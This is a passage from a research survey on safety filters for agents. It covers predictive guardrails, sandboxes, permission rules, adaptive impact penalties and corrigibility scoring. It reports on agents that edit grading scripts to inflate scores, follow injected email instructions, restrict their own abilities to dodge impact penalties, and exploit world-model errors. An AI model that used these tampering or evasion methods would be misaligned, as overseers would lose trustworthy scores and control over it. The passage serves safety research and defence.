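The filter can also learn only from actions the agent takes. While a car drives at constant speed on a wet road, the model predicts its position accurately, so the error stays small even if the model still assumes dry-road braking. With that assumption, the filter starts to brake 10 m from an obstacle. A tenth of a second later, the car should have slowed from 10 to 9.5 m/s but is still moving at 9.8 m/s. This is the filter's first evidence that the model is wrong, and the car now needs 24 m to stop but has only 9 m left. A human driver might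 have tested the brakes earlier, but this filter never acts just to check its model.

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and don't claim a formal guarantee of safety. They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the ball's radius. With the settings from the simulated arm, there is a 95% chance that this happens in at most 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. For longer runs, the limit approaches 30%. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones used for calibration, which may not hold if those recordings contain no recoveries by the fallback. The search for the worst point also slows the filter. On the real arm, each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this was within the 67 milliseconds available.

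## Language-model agents: forecasts compared with checks on the actual state

A robot's safety filter predicts where the arm or the car will be, and the next camera image shows how far off the prediction was. An agent that edits files, sends emails and fills in web forms has no equations of motion, so designers usually use a language model to predict, in words, what an action will lead to. A predictive guardrail uses this forecast to decide whether to allow the action.

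### A forecast in words

*SafePred* gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project. The code doesn't run, so the agent proposes changing the system-wide version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem, and a reactive guardrail, which judges only the current state and the proposed action, would probably approve it. But the change breaks the package manager and other services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

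The predictive guardrail gives a language model the user's task, a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model forecasts the immediate change on the screen and the long-term effect, such as an obstacle that the agent can't remove later. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives the forecast with some advice, revises its plan and proposes another action.

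In *SafePred*'s long-term forecast, the model describes the eventual outcome directly, without predicting each screen on the way. *SafePred* avoids step-by-step prediction because errors build up and an attacker may add something to a web page at any point.

Several related systems appeared in 2026. Zhao and colleagues describe *SafeMCP* (2026) as combining look-ahead reasoning with a filter on the tools an agent may use. JANUS trains the forecast and the safety judgement together, so that the model learns to predict whatever helps the judgement. DreamGuard also builds its guardrail on a world model of risks, with an emphasis on efficiency.

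### How much the forecasts added

The experiments in *SafePred* used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the forecaster. HarmonyGuard, the reactive guardrail used for comparison, also ran on Qwen3-Max. The experiments included 100 tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, set in ordinary desktop programs, where the danger comes from either the agent's own mistakes or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads). WASP has 84 tasks with prompt injections on websites.

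| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the policies | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| *SafePred* | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The predictive guardrail did best on all four measures, but its largest gains were on WASP, where the paper classes every attack as a short-term risk. The guardrail was built to address delayed harm, which only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve. The agent followed the policies in 41 of those 44 tasks without any guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard, and in all 44 with the predictive guardrail. It also followed them in all 44 with the general safety prompt, but completed only one task.

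The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for its own guardrail on these 44 tasks, but this repeats the figure for all 100 tasks. Its other results imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail and 3 with HarmonyGuard. The evidence on delayed harm therefore consists of three more tasks without a violation and one more completed than with no guardrail. *SafePred* acknowledges that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations.

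Another test suggests that much of the benefit came from the guardrail's advice on what to do instead. Several guardrails labelled each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, so they could not influence the agent. The predictive guardrail was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. That one-point difference in accuracy can hardly explain the 21-point difference in completed tasks.

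The results also depended on the quality of the forecaster. An 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the forecasts of larger ones, raised compliance on OS-Harm from 87% to 94% but completion only from 22% to 23%. Small models without this training often treated reasonable exploration as dangerous. With the large forecaster, an average task used 248,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of 133,000 and took about three times as long. HarmonyGuard was just as slow but used 159,000 tokens.

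### Simulating consequences during training

A designer can avoid the delay by running the simulations in advance and training the model on the results. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that give advice, which causes harm only if somebody follows it.

The method starts with a question and a draft answer. A language model lists events that might follow if people acted on the answer, then events that might follow from those, and so on. It rates each event as low, medium or high in both likelihood and severity. For the events with the highest ratings, it names the groups of people affected, such as small business owners, and describes their likely concerns. The original model then rewrites its answer using these descriptions.

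In the training stage, each rewritten answer R₁ is paired with a less preferred one R₀. The model learns to favour R₁ by minimising

−log σ(β · [log(P(R₁)/P_ref(R₁)) − log(P(R₀)/P_ref(R₀))])

Here P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, P_ref is that probability before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the rewritten answer and halving that of the other reduces the loss to 0.63. After training, the model answers without simulating anything. This is a grade 3 check, like a stored safety value, because the forecasts are already in the model's parameters.

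Sun and colleagues first tested the rewriting without the training stage, on a model with little safety training. GPT-4o compared the rewritten answers with answers improved by other methods. On direct harmful requests, the rewritten answers won at least 92% of the comparisons. On a benchmark of harmful requests hidden in long stories, they won between 52% and 61% and lost between 25% and 31%. After the training stage, the method still beat the other methods, but by less and with more ties. It also improved by over 20% on a new set of 100 prompts about indirect harm.

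These tests measure whether another language model prefers the answers, not whether the predicted events would happen. The closest thing to a check against reality is a single case modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which an engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The first draft helped, but the rewritten answer warned of investigations and public anger. The researchers removed the names and dates, but the story is so well known that the model may still have recognised it.

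### Optional and enforced forecasts

Zhao and colleagues used three settings to separate the forecast from the gate that acts on it. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast for an action and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and sent it back for revision if the forecast risk was too high, as in *SafePred*. The benchmarks' own permissions and tool restrictions applied in all three.

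Four models, each acting as its own forecaster, ran in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office work with rules about tools, files and the flow of information. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 85% of tasks were safe. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Its "safe success" score is the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks. The table compares runs without forecasts with runs in which a gate enforced them.

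| Model | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: completion | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 → 85.10 | 83.63 → 82.41 | 22.98 → 22.36 | 77.64 → 77.64 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 → 72.20 | 88.07 → 88.16 | 20.38 → 32.98 | 96.18 → 92.55 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 → 74.50 | 85.69 → 77.26 | 28.29 → 21.15 | 98.68 → 94.23 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 → 78.29 | 89.81 → 85.15 | 27.50 → 26.00 | 97.50 → 94.00 |

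On the digital tasks, enforced forecasts raised safety adherence for all four models. Gemini's gain is small enough that it could be partly noise, since three runs of Qwen without forecasts differed by two points. GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra also completed noticeably less of their work. On the household tasks, only Gemini's safe success improved, while GLM's fell by seven points.

Optional forecasts had less effect, changing safety adherence on the digital tasks by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. The agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their proposed action afterwards, but in the recorded cases, at most 20% of these changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one run, an agent about to file a compliance report received a forecast of zero risk and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

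In the household results, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast, yet its safe success was 22.0% when forecasts were available and 27.5% when they weren't. Unless merely offering forecasts made it less safe, differences of five or six points can arise by chance. The small declines for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra in the table are therefore not good evidence that enforced forecasts do harm. GPT-5.6-Terra's decline even becomes an increase, from 29.4% to 31.6%, if we leave out runs whose safety the benchmark couldn't determine.

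Enforcing forecasts had a much clearer effect on token use. The average digital task used 850,000 tokens instead of 135,000, or 6.3 times as many, and household tasks used 3.2 times as many. Each time the gate rejects an action, the agent has to read the feedback and propose another, which the forecaster then has to assess.

The trade-off between safety and task completion remained when a different model made the forecasts. Enforcement raised Qwen's safety adherence by 2.7 points when Gemini made the forecasts and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, compared with 8.3 points when Qwen made its own. Task completion fell slightly with both outside forecasters.

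### Risks several steps away

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular later action would break a rule. They asked about actions as late as the sixth on the digital tasks and the third on the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

Overall accuracy stayed fairly high, but it is as misleading here as it was for the pan of wax, because most actions are safe. Recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags, is more useful. For several models, both recall and the ability to identify the rule involved dropped sharply after the first action. In the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B did worse on both measures at every later step than at the first, whether it predicted each intermediate step or judged the later action directly. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents'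 environments, had steadier recall when it judged later actions directly.

Compounding error, which also affects the robot filters, is only part of the explanation. To predict whether the sixth action will break a rule, the forecaster also has to guess what the agent will choose to do before then. Suppose the agent is reading an internal report now and will publish it, with people's names included, two steps later. Reading the report doesn't cause the violation, so a gate should allow it, but a forecaster that fails to predict the publication still loses a point. The test is therefore harder than deciding whether the current action is safe, and closer to what a guardrail would need to do to warn about a plan before the agent carries it out.

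### Safety gains from bad forecasts

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts on the digital tasks to test whether the forecasts' content mattered. In one condition, the gate kept the original verdict but the agent received an unrelated explanation, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed both the verdict and the explanation. The results for Qwen3.5-27B were as follows.

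| What the guardrail used | Safety adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed forecasts produced better safety adherence than correct ones. With Gemini, they produced a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Reversing the forecasts makes the gate block actions that look safe, which stops nearly all work because most proposed actions are harmless. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that the agent has good judgement.

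The results with unrelated explanations are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents don't use the forecasts' content faithfully. But four of their five alterations, including this one, kept the verdict that controls the gate, so the gate could still block the right actions even when the agent didn't know why. These alterations removed the advice on what to do instead, which probably explains why Qwen completed less. GLM showed the same pattern, while Gemini's safety and completion both fell. No condition used a gate that blocked the same number of actions at random, which would have shown how much the verdict itself contributes.

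Good advice may fail if the agent can't follow it. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator had no switch for that object. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster now rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, because it judged that careful pouring could manage the hazard, although the danger had not changed. The gate let the action through, and the safety check failed.

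### Running the action in a copy

A sandbox replaces the forecast with an observation. The system copies the current state, executes the proposed action in the copy, and checks the result against the safety rules. The real environment changes only if the result passes. This still looks one step ahead, but the software produces the next state, so a language model doesn't have to predict it.

The sandbox clearly outperformed the model's own forecasts for one of the three models, Gemini. Gemini's safety adherence was 82.4 with the sandbox and 72.2 with forecasts, and its completion was 89.7 and 88.2. Safety adherence was about the same under both methods for Qwen (84.7 with the sandbox and 85.1 with forecasts) and GLM (73.8 and 74.5), but Qwen's completion was four points lower with the sandbox. These are the only results in this group of papers that compare a forecast with an observed outcome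 on the same tasks.

Violations remained for all three models. A sandbox tests one action at a time with whatever safety checks are available, so a series of actions that are harmful only in combination can pass. The change of Python version would probably pass too, because the upgrade itself succeeds and the package manager fails only when someone next uses it. To catch that failure, someone would have to think of running the package manager in the sandbox as well.

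Sandboxes are also limited to what the system can copy. It can easily copy a folder of files, but not a bank's computer or the person who receives an email. A sandboxed email can show who would receive which text, but not what they would do with it.

### Permission rules

Many harmful actions can be recognised without a forecast, because the agent had no reason to take them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces the principle of least privilege, under which an agent may make only the tool calls its task requires. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks it if no rule allows it.

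Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The agent now needs to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once it knows the name, the rules allow posts to that name only. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent follows the instruction and tries to forward the inbox, but no rule allows sending email, so the call fails. The agent then posts its summary as planned.

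A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This model could fall for the hidden instruction too. A separate program therefore compares the set of calls allowed by the new rules, A(P′), with the set allowed by the old ones, A(P). The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade. Any other change needs approval. The program is a logical solver and doesn't read the emails, so a persuasive text can't influence it. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval in the experiments.

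Shi and colleagues tested the rules on two prompt-injection benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. These figures come from a setting that approved every change automatically, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the rules reduced them to zero. Newer models resist injections better even without the rules, but the rules still reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

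The rules check the name and arguments of a call, not the state of the world. The state matters only when it leads the language model to propose a change in the rules, as the Slack name did. POLAR, the reversibility check for software tools, by contrast rebuilds a snapshot of the database. Writing the rules also requires forecasting which calls the task will need. If the forecast is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and if it is too broad, an attacker can use the unneeded calls that the rules allow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that the guarantee is only as good as the rules and that hostile text may lead an update to relax them. The approval step addresses the risk from hostile text, provided that whoever approves the changes reads them.

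Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. Slow harms often stay within the agent's permissions too. An agent that may run installation commands can change the computer's version of Python unless somebody has written a condition against it. The rules are also applied to each call separately, so an agent that may transfer up to $100 at a time can move $5,000 in fifty transfers that each satisfy the condition.

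Least privilege stops some delayed harms without predicting them. *SafePred* mentions an agent that deletes log files, which makes a later audit impossible. If the task didn't require deleting anything, least-privilege rules block the deletion, even if nobody had thought about audits.

### Adjusting caution after observed violations

Both a risk threshold and a set of permissions can turn out to be too loose once the agent is at work. The AUP-style method of Overman and Bayati adjusts its own strictness. At each decision, the system picks the action with the highest value of

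U(a) − λ · Δ(a)

where U(a) is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. Δ(a) is the penalty from the panel of overseers for departing from the trusted baseline action. If an action is 0.4 more useful than the baseline and has a penalty of 0.8, the system picks it as long as λ is below 0.5.

After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

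λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the user will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the weight λ by 0.285 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.015, so the weight holds steady when one decision in twenty is a violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions with V violations, λ has changed by η · (V − αT). But λ can't grow forever. Above some level λ*, the penalty outweighs any advantage in usefulness, so the system always picks the baseline, which by assumption causes no violations, and λ falls again. It can exceed λ* by one step at most, which gives

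V/T ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the last term is 11/T. After 300 decisions, violations can make up at most 8.7% of the total when the target is 5%, and the limit approaches 5% as T grows. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because the proof never assumes that the future resembles the past.

This does not require a forecast of the action's consequences, although an overseer may make one. Somebody does have to notice the violations. If each violation is discovered at most D decisions later, the limit rises by D/T. With a delay of 60 decisions in the same example, it rises from 8.7% to 28.7%. The update cannot account for a harm that takes longer to appear than the system has been running. In the coding experiment, the researchers knew immediately which patches contained a planted security flaw, but a company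 might not find out until an attacker used it.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records unethical choices such as theft or betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever choice had the fewest violations. In one game, the unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward rose slightly to 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In a second game, reducing violations from 30% to 8.2% lowered the reward by about a quarter.

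One experiment compared fixed-weight AUP with an adaptive version in a grid world with changing seasons. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. Fixed-weight AUP harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. The adaptive version, set to the same target, harmed animals on 22.9% of steps and earned a reward of 70. In a 70-step winter test, the fixed-weight agent once stood still for 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the adaptive agent visited 36.

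Adapting also helped when conditions changed in the coding task. The probability that the agent had secret instructions to plant a flaw jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 problems. Over the next 100 problems, the method let flaws through in 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted over time, let flaws through in 18.2%.

### Which methods met on the same tasks

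| Comparison | Tasks in common |
|---|---|
| Predictive and reactive guardrails | OS-Harm and WASP |
| No forecasts, optional forecasts and enforced forecasts | HarnessAudit and IS-Bench |
| Enforced forecasts and a sandbox | HarnessAudit |
| Permission rules and other defences against prompt injection | AgentDojo and ASB |
| Calibrated penalty and AUP with a fixed weight | the grid with seasons |
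| Calibrated penalty and an adaptive majority vote | coding problems with planted flaws |
| Predictive guardrails and permission rules | none |
| Calibrated penalty and either of those two | none |

The missing comparisons matter most for prompt injection, where both forecasts and permission rules have impressive results. On WASP, a predictive guardrail reduced the share of tasks in which an agent broke the safety policies from 45% to 2.4%. On AgentDojo, permission rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1.0%. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, but these results don't show that rules work better, because the attacks, the starting rates and the measures were different. An agent can break a policy without doing what the attacker wanted.

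*SafePred* outperformed HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with the policies. That experiment compared two kinds of judgement by language models and did not include a fixed rule about which calls an agent may make, so it is no substitute for the missing test.

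## Agents that plan around the constraint

A planning agent picks the plan with the highest reward after penalties, so it accounts for a constraint as it would any other feature of the world. If it compares enough plans, it will find some whose effects the constraint doesn't measure, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a robot manages a forest and may not remove more than 1% of the trees in one step. If it fells 0.9% of the remaining trees at every step, it obeys the limit each time, but after 100 steps it has removed about 60% of the trees (0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40 remain).

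The limit fails because its reference point moves. Each comparison starts from the forest that the previous step left, and the stepwise inaction baseline resets in the same way. A penalty proportional to the change is less vulnerable because it applies to every tree the robot fells, but the problem returns if changes below some size carry no penalty.

A fixed reference point solves this. Measured against the original forest, the loss is 9.5% after 11 steps and 10.3% after 12, so a 10% limit stops the robot after step 11. However, the starting-state baseline also counts trees that a storm blows down, so the robot again has an incentive to interfere. Comparing the forest with what it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start excludes storm damage, but it brings back offsetting and a simulation that gets longer with every step.

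A cumulative budget counts only the agent's own actions. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, designs one for software agents, based on insurance. Every action with outside effects, such as a payment, has a toll that depends on the agent's total exposure E within a boundary, such as one company's payments in one currency over a rolling period. If an action adds ΔE to the exposure, its toll is

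Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ is an increasing function. When the tolls are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, and only the first and last values of Φ remain. Suppose Φ(E) = E², with E in thousands of dollars. One transfer of $5,000 has a toll of 25. Fifty transfers of $100 have tolls that rise from 0.01 to 0.99, but they also add up to 25, so splitting the payment gains nothing.

The agent starts with a fixed budget. A gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its cost fits within what is left, and then subtracts that estimate from the budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the action's actual cost, the total cost never exceeds the budget.

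The budget depends on forecasts, although it looks like a record of the past. Chen defines the cost of an action as the risk of loss if the agent takes it, minus the risk if it takes a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft. Both figures have to come from a simulator, a world model or an analysis of old logs. If the agent looks at these estimates when it chooses its actions, it will tend to choose actions whose costs are underestimated, and ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee that the estimates are high enough.

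The guarantee also holds only inside one boundary. If the agent can open a new session, relabel a payment or use another agent, it may get a fresh budget. Chen gives no credit for actions that reduce risk, which removes the incentive for offsetting but also means the agent gains nothing by cleaning up after itself. Once the budget is gone, the agent must use safe defaults or ask a human. Chen doesn't claim that tolls improve outcomes overall, since an agent that avoids an action with a high toll may do something worse elsewhere.

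### Giving up options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent could do as well as what it does. Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of penalty indexical because it refers to the abilities of one particular agent. In 2020 he argued that such a penalty can give an agent a reason to limit its own abilities.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight squares away. The impact penalty tracks how well the robot could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The red button is seven squares away at the start, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three squares of it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's attainable value for the red button rises from 0.9⁷ = 0.48 to 0.9³ = 0.73 as it approaches, then falls back to 0.48 as it moves away. The stepwise baseline penalizes both changes, for a total of 0.50.

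Now suppose the robot can disable its ability to move south, towards the red button, for the next 31 turns. Doing so lowers its attainable value from 0.48 to 0.03, which gives a single penalty of 0.45. It can then walk past the red button without further penalties. If the blue button is worth 2 points, or 0.86 after discounting, the robot ends up with 0.41 instead of 0.36.

The robot has paid to rule out a move it would never have made. Armstrong calls the robot time-inconsistent because its current preferences differ from its later ones. Others can exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that don't really benefit it.

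The starting-state and inaction baselines can produce the same behaviour. Both compare the robot with a version of itself that stayed seven squares from the red button. When the robot is three squares away, the difference in attainable value is 0.25. If it restricts itself so that reaching the button would still take seven turns, the difference is zero. Turner agreed that these baselines can make an agent give something up to limit its later abilities, but added that this is sometimes desirable. An agent that needs more power for its task might gain it only in one narrow area, which the penalty was meant to encourage.

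Armstrong gives the general formulation in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. If a penalty depends on the agent's potential actions, the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting those actions. For example, a robot that can't turn while walking can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. A limit on the power to do something then becomes a much weaker limit on actually doing it. The agent can also get this result by building a subagent.

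Whether this is harmful depends on what the penalty leaves out. A robot that locks its gripper before crossing a bank vault makes itself safer. But if the auxiliary rewards only track what the gripper can take, the robot could lock the gripper and gain access to the bank's computers. Penalizing lost abilities as well as gained ones helps somewhat, because the robot is then also penalized for locking its gripper. The agent can still try to keep its measured abilities exactly at the baseline while other abilities grow.

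Armstrong traced the inconsistency to calculating the penalty by searching over the agent's possible actions. A penalty that depends only on states, such as the number of broken vases, gives the agent no reason to limit which actions it can take. But the distinction is weak, because a designer can describe a locked wheel either as a missing action or as a state in which the action does nothing. Under the second description, the robot counts as time-consistent even though it behaves as before.

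### Changing the reading

An agent can also lower a penalty by changing the reading that the penalty depends on, like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested whether language-model agents would tamper with a score in this way. The agents had to improve programs that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of a sentence. The script that calculated the score was in the same folder as the program, so the agents could edit it. Their instructions asked for a better score and didn't mention changing the script.

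The agents tried to alter the scoring in half of the episodes. When the scoring script was unprotected, these attempts succeeded, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. When the researchers calculated the score with an untouched copy of the script outside the folder, none of the attempts succeeded, but the median running time rose by about 25% to 31%. Each combination of model and security setting had 240 episodes.

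The same experiment included a scripted attacker that altered the script and read the hidden test data. Protecting the script and blocking access to the data reduced its success rate from 100% to zero only when used together, because each defence stopped only one of the two attacks.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. Both models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were weak by current standards, and any change to the scoring, however clumsy, counted as an attempt. The rate was also exactly one half for both models. Each ran as two kinds of agent, so one kind may have edited the script every time and the other never. The result for the protected script is more useful because it doesn't depend on why the agents made their edits.

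Training can make tampering worse if the model learns from the corrupted score. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies this by letting a model rewrite the tests that grade its code during reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links such training to substantially higher rates of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits weaknesses in its evaluation instead of doing the task.

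An agent may also ignore a safety objective because the visible score leaves it out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this with text versions of small grid worlds that had a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Leading models earned high visible rewards while failing the hidden objectives. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one. On a test of whether an agent allows interruption, a good safety score reflected a misunderstanding of the environment.

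*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite the software they run on. If such an agent weakens a check, the next version inherits the weaker check and may weaken it further, so tampering can build up over time.

### Exploiting the forecast

An agent can get around a simulated-future constraint without altering anything in the world, by selecting plans that look good because of the world model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

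*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that optimizing in the model can favour the worse one. In principle, a model could be wrong in a harmless way, for example by rating two unequal policies as equal. The paper proves that if the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, such errors always come with a real reversal somewhere. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and trivial cases where every policy has the same value. The result holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

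The theorem doesn't say how large the reversal is, or whether a learning algorithm would find it. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. Let δ be the largest error in any probability that the model gives for the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Planning is safe in this sense if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, is at most

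H = (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

When ε is 1, the most reward available in one step, a model error of 1% gives a horizon H of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.99, requires an error of only 0.01%. If the model is completely wrong, H is 2. These are worst cases, and many models with the same error would allow longer plans.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a battle game. The policy trained only inside a learned world model, on long simulated games of 1,400 time steps. It then played the real game against the opponent supplied with the software.

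At first, the policy won no real games. Longer rollouts and a better reward raised its win rate on the favoured side to about a third, but further training made it worse. Its wins repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60 test games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. A lower learning rate didn't prevent these drops.

The simulated games gave no useful warning that real wins were falling. The correlation between real wins and simulated reward was only 0.23, and no other internal measure had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative. In the real games, kills and deaths fell together with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model overvalued safe ways to gain experience, and the reward penalized deaths, so avoiding fights looked better in the simulation than it was.

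Kieto fixed this by retraining the world model on the policy's latest real games, removing the penalty for deaths, and penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference version. A new version became the reference only after it won more real games in a separate test. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 games on the favoured side, up from 33.7% before these changes. Retraining the model accounted for about nine percentage points of the final result. The original model had predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the actual number in the policy's games.

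The reference policy in this experiment stays fixed until there is real evidence of improvement. Such evidence was easy to gather in a computer game, where the loop played about 46,000 real games, mostly to compare policies. It would be hard to gather with a robot that must not break anything. The experiment measured wins, not compliance with a safety rule. The policy won no games on the other side, although the supplied opponent didn't win there against itself either.

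Robot world models can also be too optimistic about failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined a model whose values for successful and failed attempts differed by only 0.002. Retraining it with 140 of a policy's own failures raised the difference to 0.014, while retraining it with 140 failures made by altering successful runs raised it to 0.124. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the alteration may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

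Policies don't always noticeably exploit their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a jointed pendulum had to swing upright. The paper suggests that short forecasts and replanning at every step kept the differences small. *WoVR* (2026) also limits how far errors build up by starting simulated runs from selected key frames and updating the model along with the policy.

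Tampering and model exploitation need different defences. To tamper, an agent has to act in the world and have access to the sensor or the scoring script, so restricting access can prevent it. Model exploitation needs no such access, but designers can detect it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. This comparison relies on accurate readings, so an agent that can alter the readings can also hide its model's errors. Designers should therefore protect the readings first, even if they mainly rely on simulation.

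### Safety terms that look one step ahead

If long forecasts are exploitable, a designer can limit the safety terms to the next step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown. At each step, the agent can submit an action for human approval, act without approval or switch itself off. Five terms score its choice, and the first has the greatest weight.

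| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2. Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Low impact | 0 if a set of auxiliary measures stays the same, otherwise as low as −1 |
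| 5. Task | usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes the weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

where c is a nonzero value of the low-impact score. With B = 1 and c = −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 work. An agent that acts without approval loses 14 points on the first term and can gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 on truthfulness, impact and the task. Small side effects require much larger weights. If the impact score can be as slight as −0.01, α₄ has to exceed 200 to rule out that effect, and the three weights above it have to be larger still.

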